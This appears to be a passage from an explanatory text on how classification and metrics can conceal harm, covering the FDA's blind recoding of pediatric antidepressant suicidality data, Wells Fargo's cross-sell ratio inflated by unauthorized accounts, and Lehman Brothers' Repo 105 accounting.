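The FDA considered reclassifying the events itself, but its staff lacked expertise in suicide and the obvious candidates for the job had already seen many of the cases, so it hired a group at Columbia University instead.

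### Blind recoding at Columbia

The Columbia group wrote its definitions before anyone reviewed the cases, as FDA's *Background Information on the Suicidality Classification Project* (2004) explains. It called the system the Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment, or C-CASA. A suicide attempt required self-injury and at least some intent to die. Experts could infer intent from the circumstances if the patient had denied it or the record did not mention it. Other categories covered preparations for an attempt, suicidal thoughts, self-injury without suicidal intent, self-injury with unknown intent, and events with too little information to classify.

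The events came from 25 trials with 4,562 patients aged 6 to 17. The companies had flagged 114 possibly suicidal events through a text search. The Columbia group added all accidental injuries, overdoses and serious adverse events so that it could catch cases the companies had missed, which brought the total to 427. The wider set was also needed for blinding, because experts who received only flagged events would have known that someone already considered each one possibly suicidal.

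For each event, the company wrote a short narrative from the patient's case form and other sources such as hospital records. The FDA then removed the names of the drug and the company, the patient's diagnosis, any other medicines and whether the patient had received the drug or a placebo. The Columbia group removed the doctor's and the company's original labels and any note that the event was "serious".

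Nine suicide specialists who had not worked on the trials classified the events. Three of them read each narrative separately. If they disagreed, each reviewed the case again, and if they still disagreed, a fourth expert led a discussion. Any events they still could not agree on were to be classified as indeterminate. The three readers agreed on 366 of the 427 events at first reading and on the rest after discussion.

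The FDA then checked whether people without that expertise could apply the system. Two pediatricians, a pharmacist and a psychiatrist from the agency reclassified 15% of the events, deliberately including many hard ones. They matched the experts 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.84. As in the sickle cell study, this agreement does not prove the rule right, but it gives more reason to trust these classifications than the companies' own, which were made without a shared definition of a suicide attempt.

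### Errors in both directions

The experts found 26 possibly suicidal cases that the companies had labeled as something else. Half were suicidal thoughts, one was a suicide attempt and one was preparation for an attempt. The other 11 were self-injuries of unknown intent or events with too little detail to rule suicidality out. In one case, an 11-year-old boy had held a knife to his wrist and threatened to harm himself. The companies had labeled this "exacerbation of major depressive disorder", which was accurate but omitted the threat of self-harm. The wider search included the case only because the boy went to hospital, which made it count as a serious event.

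The experts also decided that 12 of the flagged cases were not suicidal, so the total went from 114 to 128.

The experts' review cut the number of suicide attempts by more than half, from 78 to 34, counting one event per patient. The experts confirmed 33 of the 78 events that the companies had labeled as attempts and added one that the companies had missed. Agreement between the companies and the experts (kappa) was only 0.53 for attempts, compared with 0.77 for the broader question of whether an event was possibly suicidal.

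After the FDA's request, the companies over-reported the most alarming category and under-reported the milder ones, perhaps out of caution with a regulator watching. These two results don't fit well with the idea that companies simply hid whatever looked bad. But they don't excuse the earlier use of "emotional lability", because the experts assessed the companies' labels after the FDA had told everyone to search the doctors' own words. By then, GSK had already removed its suicidal events from that category.

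Recoding could not recover events that patients never mentioned, and trial doctors had not asked about suicide systematically. It also relied on narratives that the companies wrote. Patients on an active drug may also see their doctors more often because of side effects, or talk more openly as they improve, which could make suicidal thoughts seem more common on the drug than they are.

### A slightly lower risk and a stronger warning

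Using the companies' labels, FDA epidemiologist Andrew Mosholder had already found in *Suicidality in pediatric clinical trials with paroxetine and other antidepressant drugs* (2004) that serious suicide-related events were nearly twice as common on the drugs as on placebo. According to California Healthline's *FDA Analysis Supports Mosholder Report on Antidepressants*, he planned to present this finding at a public meeting in February 2004 but did not, and a senior FDA official said the results were not final.

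That August, Mosholder compared his estimates with a colleague's new ones based on the Columbia classifications. *Office of Drug Safety Cover Memorandum* (Seligman and Trontell, 2004) includes the comparison as an attachment. In the table, 1 means no difference between drug and placebo, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data.

| Trials | Company labels | Columbia labels |
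|---|---|---|
| All trials | 1.89 (1.18–3.04) | 1.78 (1.14–2.77) |
| SSRIs for depression | 1.87 (1.10–3.18) | 1.41 (0.84–2.37) |
| Paroxetine | 2.19 (0.92–5.24) | 2.65 (1.00–7.02) |
| Venlafaxine | 1.80 (0.52–6.20) | 4.97 (1.09–22.72) |

The overall estimate fell even though the number of cases rose from 78 to 95. This was possible because the estimate is a ratio, which depends on how the cases divide between drug and placebo. The experts classified 61 of Mosholder's 78 cases as definitely suicidal and left out the other 17, most of which were self-injuries of unknown intent. They then added 16 events that the companies had flagged but not called serious, and 18 from the wider search.

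The new analysis changed the time window as well as the labels. Mosholder had counted events up to 30 days after treatment ended, including the taper, while the new analysis left out the taper and stopped one day after treatment. The difference could matter for paroxetine, because Mosholder saw signs of risk after patients stopped taking it. It is unclear how much of the small fall came from the shorter window.

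After the change, the result for the SSRI depression trials was no longer statistically significant. But 1.41 is well inside the earlier range, and the estimates for paroxetine and venlafaxine went up. Seligman and Trontell described the two sets of results as very similar. A company could still have quoted the SSRI row alone and announced that the risk had disappeared.

In October 2004 the FDA required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, about suicidal thoughts and behavior in children and adolescents taking antidepressants. The estimated risk ratio across all trials was lower than before, but its confidence interval still excluded 1. The evidence of benefit was weak. Only 3 of the 15 pediatric depression trials had succeeded, and the FDA had approved only one of the drugs, fluoxetine (Prozac), for depression in children. No patient died by suicide in the 24 company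 trials the FDA reviewed.

The FDA also added a publicly funded trial of fluoxetine, the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study (TADS), which the August figures did not include. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) reports that 10 of 109 patients on fluoxetine had a suicidal event in the first 12 weeks, and 3 of 112 on placebo did. Adding results like these would tend to raise the combined estimate again. In 2006 the FDA extended the warning to young adults.

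The recoding delayed a full warning by some months and hardly changed the overall number. The FDA's original list of suicide attempts included a slap in the face, so the agency could not have known beforehand that recoding would make so little difference.

### The same problem in duloxetine trials

The tables for duloxetine, like those for paroxetine, obscured suicidal events. In *Coding of adverse events of suicidality in clinical study reports of duloxetine*, Maund, Tendal and colleagues (2014) examined the long reports that companies file with regulators, covering nine trials of duloxetine for major depression. They searched the tables, patient listings and narratives for suicidal events and, where possible, compared the doctor's original term with the coded one. The coded tables and the narratives suggested different numbers of suicide-related events, and Maund and colleagues considered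 the narratives more informative, according to a summary in *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, a review of research that uses such reports.

This shows that the problem extends beyond one company's dictionary. Bielefeldt (2016), from the same research group, attributes the hidden events to the coding conventions as well as the dictionaries. *Major Depressive Disorder*, a published interview, advises researchers with access to older trials to recode the doctors' original terms with the latest version of MedDRA. Researchers who have only the coded tables cannot do that, and can at best ask whether their conclusions would hold under a different dictionary.

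### The dispute over the warning's effects

Critics of the boxed warning argue that it frightened doctors and families away from antidepressants, and that untreated depression then led to more suicides. Much of this argument comes from a 2007 study by Gibbons and colleagues, which linked a rise in youth suicides between 2003 and 2004 to the warning. Spielmans and colleagues, who defend the warning, reply that it came out in October 2004, too late to be a likely cause of the whole year's increase. They add that suicides in 2005 stayed at about the 2004 level, although Gibbons and colleagues had forecast a further rise.

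Part of the dispute is again about what counts as a suicidal event. A later study by Lu and colleagues found that suicide attempts among young people rose as prescriptions fell, but it used "poisoning by psychotropic agents" as a proxy for attempts. That category can include accidents and leaves out attempts by other means. Gibbons and colleagues reanalyzed fluoxetine trials and found no increase in risk, but they relied on a single question about suicide from a depression rating scale. GSK's pediatric paroxetine data are a reason to distrust that kind of question. Blinded reviewers of the adverse event reports found suicide-related events in 3.4% of patients on the drug and 0.9% on placebo, while the rating scale questions showed no difference.

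Even TADS, which used the Columbia categories, produced a misleading comparison. A later paper on its full 36 weeks reported suicidal events in 16 patients from the fluoxetine group and 12 from the placebo group, which is not a significant difference. But nine of those 12 had started taking an SSRI by the time of the event. The paper counted patients by their original group. This is standard practice when testing whether a treatment works, but here it included events in people taking antidepressants in the placebo group's total.

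## Unauthorized accounts counted as sales success at Wells Fargo

For more than 15 years, the US bank Wells Fargo published the average number of its products per customer household. It presented growth in that figure as proof that it was selling people what they needed. But from 2002 to 2016, employees trying to meet sales goals opened millions of accounts without customers' consent, and each one raised the figure. Wells Fargo was therefore counting a harm as a success, whereas GSK's coders had still listed suicide attempts as adverse events, though under a milder name.

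The main account is the *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2020) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. The order's findings come from a settlement, and in the order Wells Fargo admitted only that the SEC had jurisdiction. But a day earlier, the bank had signed the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, in which prosecutors agreed not to charge the bank if it met certain conditions for three years. In that agreement, the bank admitted the truth of a statement of facts that matches most of the SEC's account almost word for word. The bank accepted criminal responsibility for false bank records and identity theft, but not for securities fraud.

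Wells Fargo had reason to accept the prosecutors' wording to avoid prosecution, and the agreement bars it from publicly contradicting the facts. But the most damaging figures concern the bank's own internal calculations, which it was well placed to dispute.

### How an unwanted account raised the ratio

Cross-selling means selling more products to existing customers. Wells Fargo measured it with a *cross-sell ratio*:

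cross-sell ratio = accounts and products ÷ retail households

The ratio covered the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches and brought in more than half of the company's revenue. Growth in the ratio affected some executives' pay. Carrie Tolstedt headed the division from 2007 to 2016. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2020) against her, she told investors in 2014 that the ratio had risen from 5.2 to 6.17 since a merger five years earlier, and that the long-term goal was eight. The complaint's claims beyond what the bank admitted are allegations, not findings.

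Suppose a branch serves 1,000 households that have 6,000 products, a ratio of 6.00 products per household. Its staff then issue 110 debit cards to existing customers who never asked for them. The number of households stays the same, so the ratio rises to 6,110 ÷ 1,000 = 6.11, the same increase that the whole Community Bank reported for 2013.

Signing up real new customers could lower the average number of products per household because, according to Tolstedt, new households arrived with three or four products. The surest way to raise the average was to add products to existing households, whose personal details the bank already had. The formula counted products whether or not the customer had agreed to them or ever used them.

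### "Solutions" and "gaming"

Community Bank staff called accounts and products "solutions" and branches "stores". In public, the bank described its selling as "needs-based". The word "solution" implies that the customer had a problem to solve, which is doubtful when the product is a duplicate checking account. But the counts and the ratio would have been the same if everyone had said "accounts".

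"Gaming" was Wells Fargo's internal word for manipulating or misrepresenting sales to meet goals, earn bonuses or avoid punishment. It covered forging signatures, opening credit cards in customers' names and persuading people to open accounts they did not need. This looks like the euphemistic labeling that Bandura described, since "gaming" sounds more like bending a rule than committing identity theft. Managers still understood the problem, though. An internal investigator called it a "growing plague" in 2004, and another wrote in 2005 that it was "spiraling out of control".

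The bank had some checks on whether a sale was real, and employees found ways to fake the evidence:

- An employee got credit for a new checking or savings account only if it received a minimum deposit. Employees moved the money from the customer's other accounts, a practice known as "simulated funding".
- A bill-pay account earned credit only once it had made a payment, so employees encouraged customers to make token payments.
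- Employees earned rewards for setting up online banking, which required an activated debit card. They made up PINs for cards the customers had never requested.

At Wells Fargo, employees had falsified the source records, whereas in the antidepressant trials the doctors' original words survived and outsiders could classify them again. Reviewers who recoded the bank's account files blind would have found a signature, a deposit and a PIN, and would have passed many fake accounts. The bank's data did contain a clue, because millions of accounts had received exactly the minimum opening deposit from another account and then shown no further activity. Many of these, though not necessarily all, involved simulated funding.

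An investigator would have had to ask the customers, and employees had interfered with that too. They sometimes changed the phone number, email address or postal address on a new account to keep the customer from finding out about it, or to keep the bank from reaching the customer for a satisfaction survey. Millions of accounts held by non-employees had a Wells Fargo email address, a generic wrong phone number, or the address of a branch or an employee's home.

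Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the board's independent directors commissioned from an outside law firm, found that chief executive John Stumpf was too slow to question the sales practices, partly because he relied on positive results from these surveys. It is unclear how much the altered contact details improved those results. Even a survey with accurate contact details would have missed much of the harm, because customers can't complain about accounts they don't know they have. User approval of AI models, covered in a later section, similarly misses harms that users don't know about.

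### Idle accounts and the growth of 2013

An unused product stayed in the ratio until the bank closed it. The bank usually closed unfunded checking and savings accounts within 90 days, but debit cards (the largest category in the ratio) and bill-pay accounts could stay open without activity for up to four years. The SEC also alleges that Tolstedt approved delays in removing unused accounts so that the removals would coincide with something that raised the ratio.

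The sales goals made matters worse because managers set each year's goals to exceed the previous year's sales, which included fraudulent ones. In 2012 a senior staff member suggested ending incentive pay for accounts that never received money and debit cards that customers never used, but the division's leaders would not fundamentally change the sales model. That October, the division's chief risk officer asked a colleague why they were preparing a plan that everyone knew was unattainable. The colleague replied that they were "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric".

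By the end of 2013 the ratio had risen from 6.05 to 6.16, and the bank announced record cross-selling. The SEC's order breaks down the increase:

0.11 = 0.04 (a product newly added to the formula) + 0.07 (products idle for at least a year)

The new product was global remittance, a service for sending money abroad. Customers already had these accounts, but the bank began counting them during 2013 without telling investors. Without the new product and the additional idle products, the ratio would not have grown.

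The bank left inactive remittance accounts out of the count but included other kinds of inactive accounts, so remittance accounts raised the count less than they could have. Excluding them also means that the bank could separate active accounts from inactive ones two years before it calculated a ratio that did so for all accounts.

Adding a product to the formula can be an honest reclassification, since a remittance account is as real as a savings account. For the change to be honest, the bank only had to announce it and publish the ratio with the new product (6.16) and without it (6.12).

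The independent directors' consultants later looked at the funding rate, the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers had put more than a trivial sum. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then recovered to more than 95% by 2016. The cross-sell ratio rose while account quality fell, and slipped after 2014 as quality improved. The funding rate is only a rough guide, since customers may leave an account empty for many reasons and simulated funding may have made some fake accounts look real, but it was a much better warning than the cross-sell ratio.

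The same pattern explains Tolstedt's answer in May 2014, when an analyst asked her why growth in the ratio was slowing. It was slowing in significant part because the bank had begun to control misconduct, so employees were opening fewer bad accounts. Tolstedt instead mentioned customers who closed certificates of deposit, customers who refinanced home equity loans, and new households that started with few products. She told the audience that none of this was "bad news". The SEC found that she had no evidence that two of these three trends were meaningfully affecting growth that year. The drop in bad accounts was arguably good news for customers, but she could not have mentioned it without revealing where the earlier growth had come from.

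### The SEC's question about the formula

On December 29, 2014, SEC staff wrote to the bank to ask how it calculated the ratio and how much the method had changed in five years. Wells Fargo (2015) replied on January 12 that the ratio represented "all retail products used by customers in retail banking households". It had previously described the ratio as products "per household" or products "sold". The calculation still included idle accounts, but the bank now described the ratio as a measure of use.

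Community Bank executives knew that the ratio included many products customers did not use, and the bank later admitted that the word "used" was misleading. The wording could be defended on the grounds that people say they "use" a bank when they only have an account there. The letter apparently takes the word in this loose sense when it defines a retail household as one that "uses" at least one product from a list. But investors who read "products used" had no reason to ask how many of the products sat idle, as they might have if the wording had been "products sold."

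The bank also stated in the letter that products counted only if they had the potential for revenue and "long-term viability". A debit card the customer had never heard of seems unlikely to have met that standard. The bank wrote that its method had "remained consistent" and that it had updated the list of products "modestly" as its offerings changed. It did not mention remittance accounts, which had accounted for more than a third of the growth in 2013.

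The SEC staff had asked a good question, and the bank answered with a definition. If the staff had asked how many of the counted products customers had not used in the past year, the bank would have found it harder to answer with wording alone. The SEC has since issued guidance on such metrics, which a later section covers.

### A more honest ratio that the bank did not publish

Several months after changing its description of the cross-sell ratio to "products used", the Community Bank started to develop a ratio that fitted the description, called "active cross-sell". In the process, its leaders recognized that as many as 10% of the products it had been counting had gone unused in the previous 12 months. The bank considered giving investors the new ratio but never did, partly because executives feared that it would prompt questions about past sales practices. Wells Fargo admitted these facts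 in its agreement with the Department of Justice.

According to the SEC's complaint, Tolstedt's team showed the chief executive a comparison in January 2016 based on the third quarter of 2015. The reported ratio was 6.13 and the active ratio was 5.17, about 16% lower. Early drafts of an investor presentation put the inactive share as high as 20%. These figures probably differ from the 10% because they define inactivity differently, since an account that has been idle for a month may not have been idle for a year.

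These percentages are not estimates of fraud, because many people request a debit card and never use it. An unused card also does less harm than the unauthorized accounts that generated fees or damaged credit ratings.

The SEC alleges that the team then reworded its drafts. By the end of February 2016 it had removed the explicit reference to "inactive" accounts, because of concerns that investors would connect them with the misconduct. By mid-March it had changed "active cross-sell" to "dynamic cross-sell" for similar reasons. Readers are less likely to ask about inactive accounts when the metric is called "dynamic" rather than "active". By the time Tolstedt spoke to investors in May, the new ratio had been removed from the presentation.

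The team's reasons for proposing the active ratio were not purely honest either. The team expected it to start growing again much sooner than the official ratio, because the bank was closing old idle accounts, which was lowering the official one.

Tolstedt's team had also proposed counting only households with a checking account, which would raise the ratio. The bank adopted that change in its report for the second quarter of 2016. The table compares the ratios before and after the change.

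| Month | As first reported | With the new definition of a household |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 6.16 | 6.36 |
| November 2014 | 6.17 | 6.37 |
| May 2015 | 6.13 | 6.32 |
| November 2015 | 6.11 | 6.31 |
| February 2016 | 6.09 | 6.28 |

The bank disclosed this change and recalculated the earlier figures, as an honest reclassification requires, and the decline after 2014 remained visible. But its staff had proposed two changes, and the bank made only the one that raised the ratio. It left out the larger one, which would have lowered the ratio.

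### How the practice came to light

The problem became public through newspaper reporting, not because anyone outside the bank discovered it by studying the ratio. In October 2013 the Los Angeles Times reported that Wells Fargo had fired about 30 employees in the Los Angeles area for sales misconduct. In December the newspaper published a longer article based on internal documents and interviews with 35 current and former employees from nine states. They described forged signatures, credit cards ordered without permission, and bankers who begged relatives to open accounts. The City of Los Angeles sued the bank on May 4, 2015.

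In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, $50 million to the city and county of Los Angeles, and $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), its main supervisor, in settlements that also required it to compensate customers. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* puts the number of unauthorized accounts at up to 2.1 million. The board learned only through these settlements that the bank had fired about 5,300 employees for sales violations. The bank ended its product sales goals that autumn and stopped publishing the ratio.

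The shares then fell sharply on three occasions, reducing the company's market value by about $7.8 billion. This is some evidence that investors cared about what the ratio had concealed, although they were also reacting to the political outcry and possible further penalties.

The 2020 agreements cost the bank another $3 billion. That total included $500 million to be returned to investors, according to the SEC's *Wells Fargo to Pay $500 Million for Misleading Investors About the Success* (2020). Stumpf later paid $2.5 million to settle SEC charges over the ratio, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Hits Ex-Wells Fargo CEO Stumpf With $2.5M Fine* (2020). The SEC found that he had certified statements he should have known were misleading.

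### What the supervisor missed

The OCC had the warnings years before the newspaper did. In January 2010, its examiners asked Tolstedt about some 700 whistleblower complaints concerning gaming. She replied that the number was high mainly because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated. In effect, she presented a count of harm as evidence of a healthy culture. A high count can be such evidence, since staff call a hotline more when they trust it. The examiners could have tested her explanation by reading the complaints, but the OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found no evidence that they investigated the cause or asked the bank for an analysis.

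Later that year, examiners reviewed 14 cases from the bank's ethics hotline, spread across all types of complaint, and found no problems. They also wrote that they knew of no assessment of the risks of aiming for eight products per household, but took no adequate action. A 66-day review of employee pay, planned for 2011, became a 20-day review of how the bank's auditors covered pay.

In 2013 examiners reviewed the branch incentive program at a "high level" without testing any individual allegations. In a January 2014 letter to the bank, sent after both newspaper articles had appeared, they reported no features that would encourage aggressive selling.

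The examiners gave the Treasury's inspector general their reasons. They regarded checking and savings accounts as low-risk because banks do not fail over them. The bank had a good reputation, and the examiners were short of staff and busy with other problems there. They also considered 30 firings immaterial in a workforce of about 200,000. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020) concluded that the OCC could have acted sooner, and the OCC agreed.

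The bank also reported firings under a narrow definition. Managers told the OCC about 30 dismissals in January 2014. In May 2015 the OCC received a figure of 230, which covered people who had been fired or had resigned after one set of investigations into simulated funding. The Community Bank was firing at least 1,000 people a year for sales misconduct of all kinds. According to the SEC's complaint, Tolstedt gave the board's risk committee the same figure that month and left out the annual total. The bank has admitted that some of the division's leaders gave the OCC information in 2015 that minimized the problem.

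## Borrowing recorded as sales at Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers was a large US investment bank that filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. In its last year, it made its debts look smaller by recording some short-term borrowing as sales of securities, a technique its staff called "Repo 105". Lehman may have followed the accounting standard, which in some circumstances allowed a company to record a loan as a sale, whereas employees at Wells Fargo had broken the law to raise the cross-sell ratio.

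The main account is the *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), by the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner. Valukas came across Repo 105 while looking into Lehman's internal audits of its risk controls. His team worked for more than a year and collected over five million documents, according to The Economist's *Oh, brother* (2010).

### Why a repo normally counts as debt

A repurchase agreement, or repo, is in substance a short-term loan. A bank hands over securities, such as government bonds, for cash and agrees to buy them back at a set time for the same amount plus interest. The securities serve as collateral and are usually worth slightly more than the cash. In late 2007 and 2008, Lehman typically gave about $102 of easily traded securities for every $100 it borrowed.

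Repos are a legitimate and common way for banks to raise money. Because the bank must buy the securities back, it normally keeps them on its balance sheet, the statement of what it owns and owes. It records the borrowed cash as an asset and the duty to repay it as a liability.

Investors cared about these totals because of leverage, the amount of assets a company holds for each dollar of its owners' money. A bank with leverage of 20 loses all of its owners' money if its assets fall in value by 5%. Lehman emphasized a version called net leverage:

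net leverage = net assets ÷ tangible equity

Net assets exclude some items Lehman considered low-risk, such as securities it held as collateral for loans to others. Tangible equity is roughly the owners' capital minus intangible assets such as goodwill.

### How extra collateral turned a loan into a sale

In a Repo 105 transaction, Lehman gave at least $105 of bonds for $100 in cash. (With shares it gave about $108, and Valukas uses "Repo 105" for both.) Otherwise the deal was an ordinary repo, and Lehman could use the same contract and securities and largely the same lenders. It still received the income from the securities, paid interest on the cash and had to buy the securities back, usually after seven to ten days. It cost Lehman more than an ordinary repo, and most lenders had not asked for the extra collateral.

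Lehman accepted the cost because of SFAS 140, a standard issued in 2000 by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules. Under SFAS 140, a company could record a transfer of securities as a sale only if it had given up control of them. A company that had agreed to buy its securities back kept control if it also held enough cash from the deal to pay for "substantially all" of the cost of replacing them, in case the other side failed to return them. As a guideline, FASB wrote that cash worth 98% of the securities would typically be enough, and that it believed other arrangements typically fell "well outside" the guideline. The two kinds of repo compare as follows:

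ordinary repo: $100 ÷ $102 ≈ 98%

Repo 105: $100 ÷ $105 ≈ 95%

Lehman concluded that cash worth 95% of the bonds it had handed over was too little to fund replacements, so it had given up control of the bonds and made a sale. This result is strange, because pledging more property for the same loan let Lehman leave the loan out of its liabilities. A $5 shortfall on $105 of bonds would hardly have stopped a bank of Lehman's size from buying replacements. But Lehman's reading was fairly close to what FASB had written.

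Lehman's systems first recorded each deal as a loan, and staff then reclassified it as a sale by hand. For every $100 borrowed, they also recorded a $5 asset, because Lehman would later get back $105 of securities for $100. The $100 debt therefore appeared in the accounts only as a $5 asset.

FASB defined "borrowing" narrowly, leaving out loans with unusually generous collateral, and Lehman designed loans to fall outside the definition. Goodhart's law also applies to some extent, because Lehman did change its behavior by handing over more collateral, but it still had to repay the same $100.

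### The effect on leverage

To reduce its leverage, Lehman had to record a loan as a sale and then use the cash to repay other debts, which it did shortly before the end of each quarter. Recording the sale was not enough, because the cash replaced the securities in Lehman's total assets. Valukas illustrates this with a simplified balance sheet on which Lehman has $27 billion in equity and $800 billion in assets, including $350 billion that net leverage excludes. The table shows what happens if Lehman then borrows $50 billion.

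| Step | Total assets | Net leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before borrowing | $800 billion | 16.7 |
| Ordinary repo | $850 billion | 18.5 |
| Ordinary repo, after repaying other debts | $800 billion | 16.7 |
| Repo 105 | $800 billion | 16.7 |
| Repo 105, after repaying other debts | $750 billion | 14.8 |

In the last row, net leverage is (750 − 350) ÷ 27 ≈ 14.8. Lehman owes as much as it did at the start, but $50 billion of that debt is missing from the balance sheet. A few days into the new quarter, Lehman would borrow money to buy the securities back, and both the assets and the debt would return to the balance sheet.

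The actual figures for the last three quarters that Lehman reported in full were similar:

| Quarter ending | Securities removed | Reported net leverage | Without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Financial Training Partners' *Lehman Brothers what's all the fuss about* argues that the difference between net leverage of 12.1 and 13.9 is not decisive, and that no rating agency told Valukas it would have changed Lehman's rating. The table partly supports this argument. Between November and May, reported net leverage fell by 4.0 and the corrected figure by 3.9, so nearly all of the improvement would have appeared without Repo 105.

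Lehman had set itself a net leverage target of less than 12.5 for May, and chief financial officer Erin Callan told analysts that it had met the target. Without Repo 105, it would have missed by a wide margin. Ernst & Young, Lehman's auditor, had noted in its working papers that anything that moved net leverage by 0.1 or more was usually material, meaning large enough to matter. Repo 105 moved it by 1.7 to 1.9. The rating agencies told Valukas that they would have wanted to know about Repo 105, though they did not say for certain that their ratings would have been different.

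### "Another drug we r on"

Lehman had used Repo 105 since about 2001, generally for $20 billion to $25 billion at a time. From mid-2007, investors and rating agencies pressed investment banks to reduce their leverage. Lehman owned many mortgages and property investments that it could sell only at a loss, and selling them cheaply would have cast doubt on the values it gave to the rest. Repo 105 was easier, but Lehman used it almost entirely with safe, easily traded securities, so the assets that worried investors stayed on its balance sheet.

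Lehman's staff were frank among themselves about the purpose of Repo 105. In February 2008, the day before the quarter ended, a manager with a balance sheet target to meet asked a colleague for another $2 billion through Repo 105 or real sales, adding, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." That April, Bart McDade, a senior executive who had just taken charge of reducing the balance sheet, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on". When Australia's central bank asked why Lehman wanted such a deal, an employee suggested a vague answer because "the more people that know the truth, the more dodgy it can be".

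Lehman had internal limits on these transactions. The total was not supposed to exceed $25 billion at the end of a quarter, or 120% of the daily average. Ed Grieb, the former global financial controller, said the rules on steady use were meant to ensure a legitimate business purpose. Valukas could find no reason for the limits except to keep the transactions from attracting attention. Lehman did not follow them, and the total doubled from $24.7 billion on April 30, 2008 to $50.4 billion on May 30.

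Analysts came close to asking about Repo 105. In June 2008, one asked Callan about possible criticism that Lehman had sold only the assets that were easiest to sell. Callan gave examples of property loans that Lehman had sold and did not mention Repo 105. A week later, another analyst asked whether the sales had come mostly early or late in the quarter. Callan's successor, Ian Lowitt, replied that they "were spread over the whole quarter". This may have been true of the permanent sales, but the temporary ones had surged at the end of the quarter.

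### The English legal opinion

Besides the extra collateral, a sale under SFAS 140 required the securities to be out of reach of Lehman's creditors, even in bankruptcy. Companies normally showed this with a lawyer's opinion that the deal was a "true sale". Lehman could not find a US law firm that would write one. Linklaters, a law firm in London, wrote an opinion that covered deals by Lehman's London subsidiary under English law.

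Lehman's US businesses then transferred securities to the London subsidiary, which used them in Repo 105 deals on their behalf. At the end of February 2008, these securities made up $14.9 billion of the $49.1 billion total. Linklaters had written its opinion only for the London subsidiary, although Lehman could show it to its auditors. The opinion did not mention US accounting rules. Grieb knew that no US opinion was available and that US securities were going to London, but he told Valukas, "I never linked the issues in my head".

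Lehman does not seem to have been searching for the correct category, because when it asked for a legal classification in one country and could not get it, it moved the securities to a country where it could.

### What the auditor and regulators saw

Lehman discussed the idea with its outside auditor, Ernst & Young, before adopting the policy in 2001. The auditor's papers from 2008 show that it also checked the value of the small assets that Repo 105 left on the balance sheet. These came to $4.8 billion for the quarter ending in February, when Lehman had removed $49.1 billion of securities from the balance sheet. The auditor therefore knew about the practice, but it would not give Valukas an opinion on whether the amounts were material.

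In May 2008 Matthew Lee, the senior vice president in charge of Lehman's global balance sheet, wrote a letter to management raising concerns about the bank's accounting. He also spoke to Ernst & Young about Repo 105, and later told Valukas that Lehman "had way more leverage than people thought". Valukas found enough evidence to support a claim that Ernst & Young had been negligent, partly by not telling the board's audit committee about Repo 105 or Lee's allegations.

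The SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York both had staff on site at Lehman in 2008, but neither knew about Repo 105. Lehman's board, the rating agencies and the outside lawyer who helped prepare Lehman's public filings did not know either. The lawyer had assumed that Lehman treated repos as loans, because that was the general rule and Lehman's stated policy.

Lehman's internal balance sheets had a column for "Repo 105/108 added back", and managers received regular reports of the total. A regulator who knew to ask for these documents could easily have found the missing debt without reclassifying thousands of transactions.

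### The defense that Lehman followed the rules

When the employee worried about "the truth", a colleague replied that "what we are doing is perfectly legal", and another added that the accounting rules were very clear. This defense is serious because companies need to know in advance how to record a transaction, and it would be unfair to punish one for applying a standard as written. If a 98% guideline produces absurd results at 95%, FASB deserves some of the blame.

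Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with SFAS 140, because he thought the answer did not affect what Lehman had to disclose. Even if Lehman could leave the debt off its balance sheet, it still had to describe its financial condition to investors, including known commitments that were likely to have a material effect. Lehman knew it would have to repay some $50 billion within days. Valukas concluded that a court could find Lehman's reports materially misleading because they omitted this obligation.

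Lehman also told investors, in the notes to its accounts, that it treated repurchase agreements as "collateralized agreements and financings". It made no exception for Repo 105, although it recorded those transactions as sales. Someone who read every page would have concluded that all of Lehman's repos were on the balance sheet. SFAS 140 might justify recording a particular repo as a sale, but not telling investors that there were no such sales.

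Lehman could have published both net leverage figures for May 2008, 12.1 and 13.9, but then it would have had little reason to pay extra for the transactions. Martin Kelly, who became global financial controller in December 2007, said the transactions had no substance and that their only purpose was to reduce the balance sheet. He had warned Callan and Lowitt that Lehman's reputation would suffer if the public found out about them.

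### The lawsuits and the new rule

Valukas found enough evidence to support claims against chief executive Richard Fuld, three former chief financial officers, and Ernst & Young. That is a low standard, well short of a finding that they were liable. By April 2015, only New York's attorney general had taken enforcement action over Lehman's collapse, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2015).

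In that case, the attorney general accused Ernst & Young, Lehman's auditor, of helping it hide billions in liabilities, according to Fortune's *Cuomo sues Ernst & Young* (2010). The firm denied wrongdoing and blamed Lehman's problems on market conditions, Knowledge at Wharton reports. It settled in 2015 for $10 million. The state had sought $150 million in fees, and the firm had agreed to pay investors $99 million in a separate class action, according to Fortune's *Ernst & Young settles with NY for $10 million over Lehman auditing* (2015). Accounting Today's *Ernst & Young Will Pay $10 Million to End N.Y. Lehman Suit* reports that the firm stressed there were "no findings of wrongdoing". The settlements therefore left open whether a company can mislead investors with accounts that follow the standard.

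FASB changed the standard in April 2011 after users of financial statements raised concerns about how it defined control (FASB, 2011). Companies no longer had to consider whether the seller was able to repurchase the securities (IAS Plus, *FASB Amends Guidance on Effective Control in Repurchase Agreements*, 2011). They could therefore no longer use extra collateral to record a loan as a sale.

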